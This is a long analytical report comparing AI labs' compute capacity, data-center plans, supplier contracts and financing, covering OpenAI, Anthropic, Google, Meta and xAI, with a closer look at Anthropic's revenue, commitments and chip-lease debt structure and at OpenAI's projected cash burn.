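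Besides these two sites, Meta has announced one-gigawatt data centers in El Paso, Texas, and Lebanon, Indiana. In February 2026 it agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, with the first gigawatt due to start arriving in the second half of the year. The month before, Zuckerberg said Meta would build "tens of gigawatts" this decade. The announced sites total about eight gigawatts, so that goal depends heavily on sites Meta hasn't named or on capacity it rents.

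### What Meta rents from others

Meta builds its own data centers but is also a large customer of cloud companies. CoreWeave announced a contract with Meta of up to $14.2 billion in September 2025 and another of about $21 billion in April 2026. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, signed a $3 billion contract with Meta in November 2025. In August 2025, journalists reported that Meta would also pay Google more than $10 billion over six years for cloud services.

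Nebius announced a larger deal in March 2026. Meta will buy $12 billion of dedicated capacity, and it promised to take up to $15 billion more over five years if Nebius can't sell that capacity elsewhere. The second commitment is probably the source of the $14.7 billion commitment in Meta's October report, which also runs for five years and shrinks if the supplier resells the capacity. Meta may never use this reserve capacity, but its guarantee to buy what goes unsold helps Nebius borrow.

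Apart from that reserve, the named contracts come to about $60 billion, or 13% of Meta's purchase commitments. Chips, electricity and unannounced contracts must make up most of the remainder. Like Anthropic, Meta rents because a cloud company with a finished building can deliver in months, while a new campus takes years.

### Colossus

xAI's data centers are in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It opened Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory in 2024, and installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. Anthropic now uses the whole site, so xAI has to train its Grok models somewhere else, chiefly at Colossus 2.

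Musk said in 2025 that Colossus 2 would start with 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips. At the end of that year he announced a third building, in Southaven, Mississippi, and said it would take xAI's training capacity to almost two gigawatts. Mississippi's government put xAI's investment there at more than $20 billion. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, $20 billion would pay for about two thirds of a gigawatt.

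Musk's figures for finished capacity need checking. In January 2026 he wrote that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first one-gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI looked at satellite images and found enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Chips without cooling can't run at full load for long, so Epoch's figure is the better estimate of usable capacity that month. Anthropic has since increased its order from SpaceX, so Colossus 2 must have grown.

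### Why xAI rents to a rival

Anthropic's rent is very high compared with the cost of the machines. Its May agreement with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year. Building and equipping the roughly 450 megawatts it probably covers would cost around $13.5 billion at Epoch AI's price, so one year's rent would cover that cost, before electricity, staff and interest. Even if newer chips double both the power and the cost, SpaceX would recover the cost in less than two years. Grok would have to be far more successful for SpaceX to earn as much by using the same chips itself.

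Colossus 1 was also the easier site to give up. It holds several generations of chips, many of them H100s, which do less arithmetic per watt than the chips in Colossus 2. A large training run works best on many identical, closely connected chips, but smaller groups of older chips can be used to answer users' questions, and Anthropic was short of capacity for this in May.

The short notice period makes the decision less risky for xAI, which can take the GPUs back if Grok needs them. Until then, the rent helps SpaceX pay for newer chips. But xAI is also relieving a shortage at Anthropic, a competitor that has more customers than it can serve.

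### What xAI keeps

SpaceX's later contracts suggest that Anthropic will soon use more than half of the capacity. By December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay about two and a half times as much a month as in May. At the same price per GPU, the number it rents would rise from about 325,000 to about 800,000. The 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and the first 550,000 at Colossus 2 total only 770,000, which would leave none for xAI. Either SpaceX has installed many more chips than that or, more likely, the newer ones rent for more than $5.30 an hour.

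Estimating by power gives a more plausible split. Scaling 450 megawatts up by the same factor gives 1.1 gigawatts for Anthropic. That leaves xAI about 0.9 gigawatts for Grok if SpaceX has reached the two gigawatts that Musk planned, or 0.4 if it has reached only 1.5. Anthropic's share would be smaller if SpaceX raised its price per megawatt for the additional capacity. On any of these assumptions, xAI trains and runs Grok on much less than the full capacity of Colossus.

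The table lists yearly spending and capacity for the three companies. The estimates convert spending into IT power at $38 billion per gigawatt. The estimates for Google and Meta include equipment for purposes other than AI.

| Company | Spending | Operating capacity | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $91.4B in 2025; $195B–$205B forecast for 2026 | Average use of 3.5 GW in 2024, plus up to 6 GW bought since (estimate) | Nearly 8 GW more in 2027, if spending reaches $300B (estimate) |
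| Meta | $70B–$72B forecast for 2025; $135B–$145B forecast for 2026 | About 3.7 GW bought in 2026, not all of it open (estimate); Prometheus, 1 GW, due in 2026 | Hyperion, up to 5 GW; El Paso and Lebanon, 1 GW each |
| xAI | More than $20B in total for Southaven | More than 300 MW at Colossus 1, all rented to Anthropic; about 350 MW at Colossus 2 in January 2026 | Almost 2 GW, of which Anthropic may rent more than half |

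## Who has the most when the companies are measured the same way?

In September 2026, OpenAI appeared to have about twice as much capacity coming as Anthropic. Most of that gap came from comparing OpenAI's plans with Anthropic's contracts. On more comparable measures, OpenAI is still ahead, usually by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Google owns more AI chips than either company uses.

### The September ratios

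Parekh compared OpenAI's $750 billion forecast with the $517 billion of deals that The Information had counted for Anthropic, and OpenAI's 30-gigawatt goal with Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts.

750 / 517 = 1.45

30 / 14.8 = 2.03

Adding the 1 to 2 gigawatts that Anthropic already had lowers the capacity ratio to between 1.8 and 1.9.

OpenAI's figures include compute it hasn't ordered yet, which makes Anthropic look too small in comparison. But OpenAI's forecast stops at 2030, while many of Anthropic's contracts run for ten years or more, which has the opposite effect. These errors partly cancel out, so the dollar ratio could be too high or too low.

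Two months later, the same comparison put Anthropic ahead. Its November total of $900.9 billion is 1.2 times both OpenAI's $750 billion forecast and the roughly $730 billion of contracts OpenAI has signed. But Anthropic's total includes building leases, while the $730 billion leaves out OpenAI's rent in Ohio. Adding about $390 billion for Ohio would bring OpenAI to $1.12 trillion, and it would lead by 1.2 to 1 again.

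Alphabet reports similar obligations of $1.05 trillion, and Meta reports about $825 billion. These sums understate the two companies' scale because both already own many chips that no longer appear as commitments.

### Spending to the end of 2030

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its obligations to fall due by the end of 2030. Three OpenAI figures cover periods that end at about the same time.

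| OpenAI figure | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's estimate for disclosed deals | 614 / 451.6 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's forecast for compute | 750 / 451.6 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's forecast for compute and infrastructure | 856 / 451.6 | 1.9 |

OpenAI's $856 billion still starts earlier, in January 2026, while Anthropic's $451.6 billion starts in October. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $9.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). Adding the $18.5 billion from those three quarters brings Anthropic's total to $470 billion and lowers the ratio of OpenAI's total to Anthropic's to 1.8.

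Anthropic will also sign more contracts before 2030, and part of that spending can already be estimated. Its total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that it expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. If those payments are spread evenly over 2028 to 2031, the period covered by an earlier version of the estimate, three quarters of them fall before 2031, and Anthropic's total rises to between $583 billion and $601 billion. OpenAI's broad forecast is then 1.4 to 1.5 times as large, and Bernstein's $614 billion is only 2% to 5% larger. The comparison with Bernstein is reasonably fair, since its analyst must also have estimated prices for some OpenAI deals that don't have one. On signed deals alone, the two companies may be nearly level through 2030, and OpenAI's lead in dollars comes mainly from compute it plans to order later.

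Comparing spending within a single year avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. For 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion. Anthropic will spend about $28 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third, or $36 billion if its spending grows by 77% in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third. OpenAI would then spend 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as Anthropic in 2026, so Anthropic has closed much of the relative gap in a year.

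### Who used the most compute at the end of 2025

Labs get different amounts of compute per dollar, so Epoch AI also estimates how much compute each lab could use for research and for answering users, measured in H100-equivalents. The estimate leaves out chips that a parent company rents to others or uses to choose which ads and posts to show. The last column shows the chips each company owned, including those it had not yet installed.

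| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Compute the company owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.98 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.31 million |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | About 0.55 million |

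The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed. Epoch assumes a 90% chance that this means IT power and divides it among Nvidia's chips according to their sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.64 million, close enough to make the estimate fairly trustworthy.

Anthropic's figure is less well supported. It relies on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts, which Blockport attributed to Anthropic but which, according to Epoch, came from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, and Epoch allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do roughly a quarter less arithmetic per watt than the rest of its fleet, so Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its computing capacity. Amazon's Indiana campus partly supports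 the estimate, since it alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently all for Anthropic.

For Google, Epoch knows roughly how many chips the company owned but has to guess who used them. It assumes that 69% were installed and running, and that Google's cloud business used half of those. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets an estimated 35% of the cloud half, for business customers who use Gemini, and 57% of the other half:

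0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Epoch says this involves significant guesswork, and DeepMind's share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The estimate for Meta is similarly uncertain, with a plausible share of 33% to 81% for its AI lab. The estimate for xAI is the most precise because SpaceX is a public company and has published chip counts, which Epoch could check against satellite images.

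The ranges overlap too much to rank most of the companies. DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. xAI almost certainly had less than OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, because the top of its range is below the bottom of each of theirs.

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also differ in what they include. Anthropic pays for the machines on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, so Epoch includes them in Anthropic's total, where they make up about 10%. OpenAI doesn't pay for the machines on which Microsoft runs its models, so Epoch leaves them out. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%, from 1.5 to 1.8 times Anthropic's.

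The order changes when the companies are ranked by the compute they own. Google comes first, with more than twice as much as Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic come last. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two thirds of the world's AI compute. The five labs in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18%.

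### Capacity now and at the end of 2027

Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026 and to double that in 2027, according to 金融界's report on the company's November 2 filing. That would give it about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2027. In a memo to investors in the spring, OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 7 to 8 gigawatts by then, and it had no reason to overstate a competitor's capacity.

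In August, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel gave a higher figure for 2026. He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that OpenAI and Anthropic would each end the year above 5 gigawatts. Parekh also shows Anthropic at 5 gigawatts this year, then 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Patel includes the machines on which Amazon sells access to Claude, but those are too small a share to explain a gap of 1.5 gigawatts. A better explanation is that the 3.5-gigawatt figure measures IT power and Patel's measures the whole site, since 3.5 gigawatts of IT power would need 4.2 to 4.9 gigawatts of site power. Either way, Anthropic's filing is the better source because it is more recent and the company is legally responsible for what it tells investors.

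OpenAI hasn't published a figure for late 2026, but Patel's 5 gigawatts looks about right. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing capacity to more than triple in 2026, to at least 5.2 million H100-equivalents. If the new chips are Nvidia's Blackwell generation, they would need about 3 gigawatts on top of OpenAI's earlier 1.9. For 2027, OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. OpenAI would have 1.4 times Anthropic's 7 gigawatts if it reached 10, and 1.7 times if it reached 12. In November, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027, so the lower ratio may be safer.

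The estimates for Google and Meta are rough and are based on the chips they own and their spending. The chips that Google owned at the end of 2025 need about 5 gigawatts, and all of them should be running by now. At $38 billion per gigawatt, its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 would pay for another 3.5 gigawatts. If DeepMind still gets 46% of the total, it has about 4 gigawatts (plausibly 2.7 to 5.7). If Google's spending reaches $300 billion in 2027, the same method gives it about 16 gigawatts at the end of that year, including about 7.5 for DeepMind. Meta would have about 4 gigawatts now and, if it keeps spending at this year's rate, 8 at the end of 2027, with about half for its AI lab. These estimates are probably somewhat high because they treat all the new spending as spending on AI equipment.

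xAI is the only one of the five labs whose own share may not be growing. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, and Colossus 1 has another 280,000. But SpaceX has taken on more tenants. From October 2026, Google is renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and a startup called Reflection AI is paying $150 million a month. Google's price is about $8,400 per GPU per month, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in May. If Anthropic pays Google's price for the capacity it has added since then, it will be renting about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

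2.1 million − 1.1 million (Anthropic) − 0.3 million (Google and Reflection) ≈ 0.7 million

xAI would then have about the same amount for Grok as at the end of 2025, or roughly half a gigawatt, even though SpaceX would own more than three times as much as it did then. Anthropic's price for the extra chips isn't public, so its share could be larger or smaller than this.

### Broadcom's figures for Anthropic

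Broadcom gives much higher figures for Anthropic than Anthropic's own filing does. On September 2, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that Anthropic would deploy 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and another 5 in 2027. He expected a further 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. OpenAI is to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of its own Broadcom chips in 2028, and Meta is to deploy 3 gigawatts in total through that year.

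Tan has raised the Anthropic figures quickly. In March he expected just over 3 gigawatts for 2027, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In June he said the 5 gigawatts of capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Broadcom's 2027 figure of 5 gigawatts doesn't fit Anthropic's filing if both measure running capacity, because doubling from 3.5 gigawatts means adding only about 3.5 from all suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft. Both can be right because a chip that Broadcom has shipped may wait for a building. Tan said that the 30 gigawatts his customers want for 2027 and 2028 might not all be in place by then, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's figures are best read as orders and expected orders for chips, many of which will start running a year or so later.

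The 10 gigawatts for 2028 matter most for the long-term comparison, because The Information's tally apparently leaves them out. The tally includes about 6 gigawatts for Google and Broadcom, which matches Tan's figures for 2026 and 2027. Adding 2028 would bring Anthropic to 26 or 27 gigawatts, close to OpenAI's goal of 30. That would also explain most of the difference between the tally and 22V Research's estimate of more than 30 gigawatts (Peterson, 2026, *Anthropic*), which draws the upper part of its range from Broadcom's call.

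Anthropic may not have a firm contract for those 10 gigawatts. An analyst on the call calculated that Broadcom earns $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, so the chips would cost around $115 billion. Other equipment and interest could bring that close to the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic leaves out of its commitments, so the two may be largely the same purchase. The financing is also at an early stage. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to fund more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, but by September they had closed only the first $35 billion, for 1 gigawatt.

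### Will two labs hold most of the world's compute by 2028?

Patel predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing capacity by late 2028. He estimated that the two are taking about 30% of the capacity that comes online in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. In round numbers, he expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. Newer chips do more computing per gigawatt, so a company that gets most of them increases its share of computing capacity faster than its share of gigawatts.

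Patel didn't give error ranges, and his numbers for 2027 are hard to reconcile with the two labs' own forecasts. If the labs took 40% to 50% of 50 gigawatts, they would add 20 to 25 gigawatts to the 10 or more they have now, bringing them to at least 30. Their own forecasts total 17 to 19 gigawatts.

The prediction for 2028 also requires the two companies to take a larger share of new compute than in 2027, because they start with 18% of the total and can't reach a majority without taking more than half of what is added. If capacity grows by the amounts Patel gives and computing per watt rises by about 43% a year, they would need around 60% of the new compute installed in 2028. Patel thinks they could get 70% to 80%, but only if they pay perhaps two to four times today's prices and Google, Meta and Amazon agree to sell. He also warned that they would lose their ability to outbid others if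 regulation or their own caution kept their best models off the market.

In an illustration from May, Epoch AI assumes the two labs grow a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share would rise from 20% in 2026 to 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. They would still become the two dominant buyers, but around 2030 instead of 2028. The later date is more believable because it doesn't require the labs to double their own forecasts for 2027.

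### Double counting

Adding up the five companies' totals would overstate their combined capacity, because the same chips often appear in two of them. Early in 2027, SpaceX will own about 1.9 gigawatts at its two Colossus sites, and Anthropic will be using perhaps half of that. Counting Anthropic's share under both companies would give a total of nearly 3 gigawatts for the two sites.

Google's capacity is harder to count because Google rents chips from SpaceX, rents other chips to Anthropic and has a cloud contract with Meta. Some of its capacity, including roughly 2.5 gigawatts for Anthropic, therefore belongs in other labs' totals, and some of theirs belongs in Google's. The dollar figures also overlap, since Alphabet's commitments can include servers it orders to fulfill Anthropic's contract. Global Data Center Hub points out that the suppliers can finance this capacity only because Anthropic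 has promised to pay for it, so neither company's figure is wrong on its own.

Counting each chip toward the one lab that uses it is the better way to compare who can train and run the largest models, while counting by ownership better shows who could take that capacity away.

### The comparison in gigawatts

For around 2030, the companies have published goals and contracts but few finished plans. OpenAI's sites in New Mexico, Ohio, Georgia and Milam County total about 14 gigawatts, of which roughly 9 should be ready by the end of 2030. For comparison, Better Data Center Project tied 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts for Anthropic to particular sites, most of which should open by 2028. The two companies are much closer by this measure than by their headline figures, although OpenAI's total leaves out its flagship Texas campus and the sites where Microsoft and Amazon provide it with compute.

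The table shows the capacity each lab can use and, where it differs, the capacity its parent company owns. The figures for Google, Meta and xAI are the estimates worked out above.

| Company | About now | End of 2027 | Around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 5 GW | 10–12 GW (company forecast) | 30 GW (company goal) |
| Anthropic | More than 3.5 GW (company filing) | About 7 GW (company filing) | 16–17 GW under contract in September; 26–27 GW with Broadcom's chips for 2028 |
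| Google | About 4 GW, of 8.5 GW owned | About 7.5 GW, of 16 GW owned | No published figure |
| Meta | About 2 GW, of 4 GW owned | About 4 GW, of 8 GW owned | "Tens of gigawatts" (company goal) |
| xAI | About 0.5 GW, of 1.9 GW owned by early 2027 | No published figure | No published figure |

- **Capacity owned:** Google has the most, about twice as much as Meta, both now and at the end of 2027.
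- **Capacity used now:** OpenAI probably has the most, about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic, but DeepMind's range is wide enough to put it first.
- **Capacity used at the end of 2027:** OpenAI should lead if it meets its forecast, with Anthropic and DeepMind too close to separate.
- **Capacity around 2030:** OpenAI has the largest stated goal of the two independent labs, but Google could be larger than both and hasn't published a number.
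- **Spending to the end of 2030:** OpenAI plans to spend 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as Anthropic, while the deals each has already made are nearly equal.

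## Can Anthropic and OpenAI pay for what they have ordered?

Anthropic's current revenue covers next year's compute commitments, and the company has enough cash to survive several years of weak growth. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, so its plan depends on new money from investors and lenders.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue. The share was higher in the first and third quarters. The first-quarter revenue figure below comes from Fortune (2026), and the other two come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

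| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7B | About $3B | About 63% |
| Second | $11.6B | $5.6B | 48% |
| Third | $17.0B | $9.9B | 58% |

About half of the third-quarter bill was for expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought because it had ordered too little in advance. Kahn reports that the company says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That matches the second quarter, when it made $2.06, but not the third, when it made $1.71.

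The higher bill helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. According to Nolan, Anthropic still made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%, if stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations are left out.

Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value, though it paid out no cash. Cash flow is a better guide to whether it can pay its suppliers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts cash flow at positive $3.9 billion for the first half of the year and calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141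 billion it had raised.

### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, mostly for compute. With no growth at all, these payments would take 87% of revenue. To bring compute back to the second quarter's share, Anthropic would need this much revenue over the same twelve months:

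$70.7 billion / 0.485 = $146 billion

That is 1.8 times the current run rate. If the $81 billion is October's revenue multiplied by twelve, revenue would have to grow by about 10% a month and reach a run rate of about $235 billion in September 2027. If Anthropic accepted the third quarter's share of 58%, it would need $121 billion in revenue, which would take growth of about 7% a month.

Recent growth is close to the higher of these rates. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, and October's run rate was 19% higher. October is two months after the middle of the quarter, so revenue was growing by about 9% a month. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, points to a warning in the same filing that it may slow sharply.

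The actual bill is also likely to be higher than $70.7 billion. That figure leaves out any compute Anthropic has yet to order for the year, and probably the fees for keeping SpaceX's data centers past the first cancellation dates.

### The November share sale

Anthropic's share sale gave it much more protection against a bad year, though it could have paid the next few months' bills without it. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each and received about $91.6 billion before fees. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The total of $117.6 billion would cover 20 months of payments at the coming year's rate, or about 12 months at the higher rate that applies from late 2027 to 2030.

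Investors bought more than Anthropic had first offered. A few days before the sale, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, EconoTimes reported. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) says was expected earlier.

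At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise another $75 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of the company. It can't count on this in an emergency, because anything that left it short of cash, such as a fall in revenue, would also lower its share price.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic can also borrow from Amazon through a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. That puts the expiry around May 2029, in the middle of the years with the highest payments.

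### Amodei's planning rule

Ordering more compute than its revenue can cover could ruin Anthropic, which is a worse outcome than losing some customers for lack of capacity. Dario Amodei's rule is therefore to plan around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which means the company expects to do better than its plan about nine times out of ten.

An example with invented numbers shows what this costs. Suppose a lab spends half its revenue on compute. Its revenue next year will most likely be about $180 billion, but it sees a one-in-ten chance of less than $100 billion. Under Amodei's rule, it orders $50 billion of compute. If revenue then heads for $180 billion, the lab needs $90 billion of compute and must either buy the other $40 billion at short notice and higher prices or turn customers away.

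Anthropic's third quarter looked much like this, which is some evidence that it had ordered cautiously. Its commitments have also grown no faster than its revenue. At the end of 2025, its purchase commitments and leases that hadn't started totaled about $105 billion, or 11.6 times its run-rate revenue of $9 billion. In November the total was $900.9 billion, or 11.1 times its run-rate revenue of $81 billion.

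But keeping the ratio steady is riskier when the company is nine times larger. A startup with $9 billion of revenue can plausibly grow tenfold in a year, as Anthropic nearly did, but growing tenfold from $81 billion would take its revenue past $800 billion. Outsiders also can't check the 10th percentile without seeing Anthropic's internal forecasts, and after a year of such growth even that low case may be too optimistic.

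### Customers can leave

The main objection to Anthropic's position, which Kahn raises, is that its customers aren't committed to it in the way that it is committed to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign for several years and promise a minimum spend. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Even if all of that arrived within a year, it would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion.

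Demand can move quickly between labs, as it did in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to OpenAI's strong new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had a slow first half but sped up after launching an earlier model in June, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Lower prices are a particular problem for a company with fixed rents, because each gigawatt brings in less revenue to cover the same rent.

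Anthropic at least has many customers. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter, and no customer provided more than 10% over the nine months, according to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous year. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. That makes it look unlikely that many will leave suddenly, but customers who raised their spending that fast could also cut it quickly.

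To estimate roughly how large a setback Anthropic could withstand, suppose its revenue stays at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030. Suppose also that its costs, apart from compute and the donation charge, stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.6 billion a quarter, or $22 billion a year.

- Revenue over 4.25 years: 4.25 × 81 = $344 billion
- Compute and other commitments due by the end of 2030: $452 billion
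- Other costs: 4.25 × 22.4 = $95 billion
- Shortfall: 452 + 95 − 344 = $203 billion

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sale brings that to about $264 billion, so it could cover the shortfall and have around $60 billion left. If revenue fell by 18%, to $66 billion, and stayed there, the money would run out at the end of 2030. Losing its five largest customers would cause a drop of about that size.

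Anthropic estimates another $150 billion to $175 billion for agreements without a fixed price. If it has to pay three quarters of that by 2031, the $60 billion surplus becomes a deficit of $50 billion to $70 billion. To avoid that, revenue would have to average $93 billion to $97 billion a year, 15% to 20% above the current run rate. The calculation ignores taxes and interest and treats available credit as cash. But it counts as spending some conditional commitments that may lapse and some pay in shares, which requires no cash. On balance, flat revenue probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic before 2030, though a large and lasting fall could.

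### How Anthropic finances a chip lease

Anthropic doesn't need to buy its chips up front, because investors lend against its promise to pay rent. Epoch AI describes in detail the largest documented example, a lease of more than a gigawatt of TPUs.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion from funds managed by Apollo, from Blackstone and from banks. This company exists only for the one transaction, so lenders know exactly which rent and which machines stand behind their loans.
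3. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive. The company therefore never owes much more than it has spent on equipment.
4. The company buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.
6. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. Broadcom then covers part of any remaining loss, up to a reported $29 billion.

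Not all the lenders get this protection. The company divided its debt into three parts, called tranches, and the riskiest pays the highest interest.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6B | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24B | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5B | 8.5% | Last | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the company still owed the full $34.5 billion, and a buyer paid $15 billion for the racks. All of that would go to the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion.

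Broadcom's promise makes the lease cheaper for Anthropic. The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, since the A2 lenders are also repaid first. If Treasury yields are around 4%, the average interest rate on the whole debt is about 6%. Repaying it in equal installments over five years would then cost about $8.2 billion a year, so the lease replaces a $34.5 billion purchase with annual payments that Anthropic can make out of revenue.

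The five Fluidstack data centers use similar financing, with Google's guarantees in place of Broadcom's. A project company borrows to construct each data center, and Fluidstack's rent repays the debt. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either take over the lease or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. Lenders there still charge 7.75%, more than the A2 lenders, probably because construction can run late and the guarantee takes effect only when the lease starts.

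### Will finance limit the growth of compute?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. Investors lent almost $50 billion for a building program that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders agreed to much of this in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply. The $4.5 billion B tranche also shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's rent and the chips alone. Both labs' revenue has since grown, which should make larger loans easier to get.

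The amount of compute the labs can finance may be limited by how much risk a few large suppliers are willing and able to guarantee. The B tranche is only 13% of the chip debt, so most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom as well as on Anthropic. If Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion for each of the 20 gigawatts that it plans to finance with Apollo and Blackstone, its guarantees would total about $580 billion. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because it shrinks as the labs pay rent, but lenders would have reason to ask whether Broadcom could pay if several labs defaulted together.

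Smaller suppliers, such as OpenAI's Ohio landlord SB Energy, already find it harder to raise money. A lab that can afford its rent may still not get its capacity if its landlord can't borrow.

### OpenAI's projected cash burn

OpenAI plans to use more outside money than Anthropic has used so far. A presentation it prepared in July forecast revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, with negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion over those five years, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after operating costs and capital expenditure, so OpenAI would need $278 billion from investors, lenders or its savings.

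OpenAI's revenue has to grow by about 77% a year to get from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years. If it grows at that rate every year, OpenAI will take in about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030. It expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same period, so it would spend more than it earned even if it had no other costs. In 2026, its expected compute spending of $50 billion is about 1.4 times its revenue, compared with about 0.6 times for Anthropic in the third quarter.

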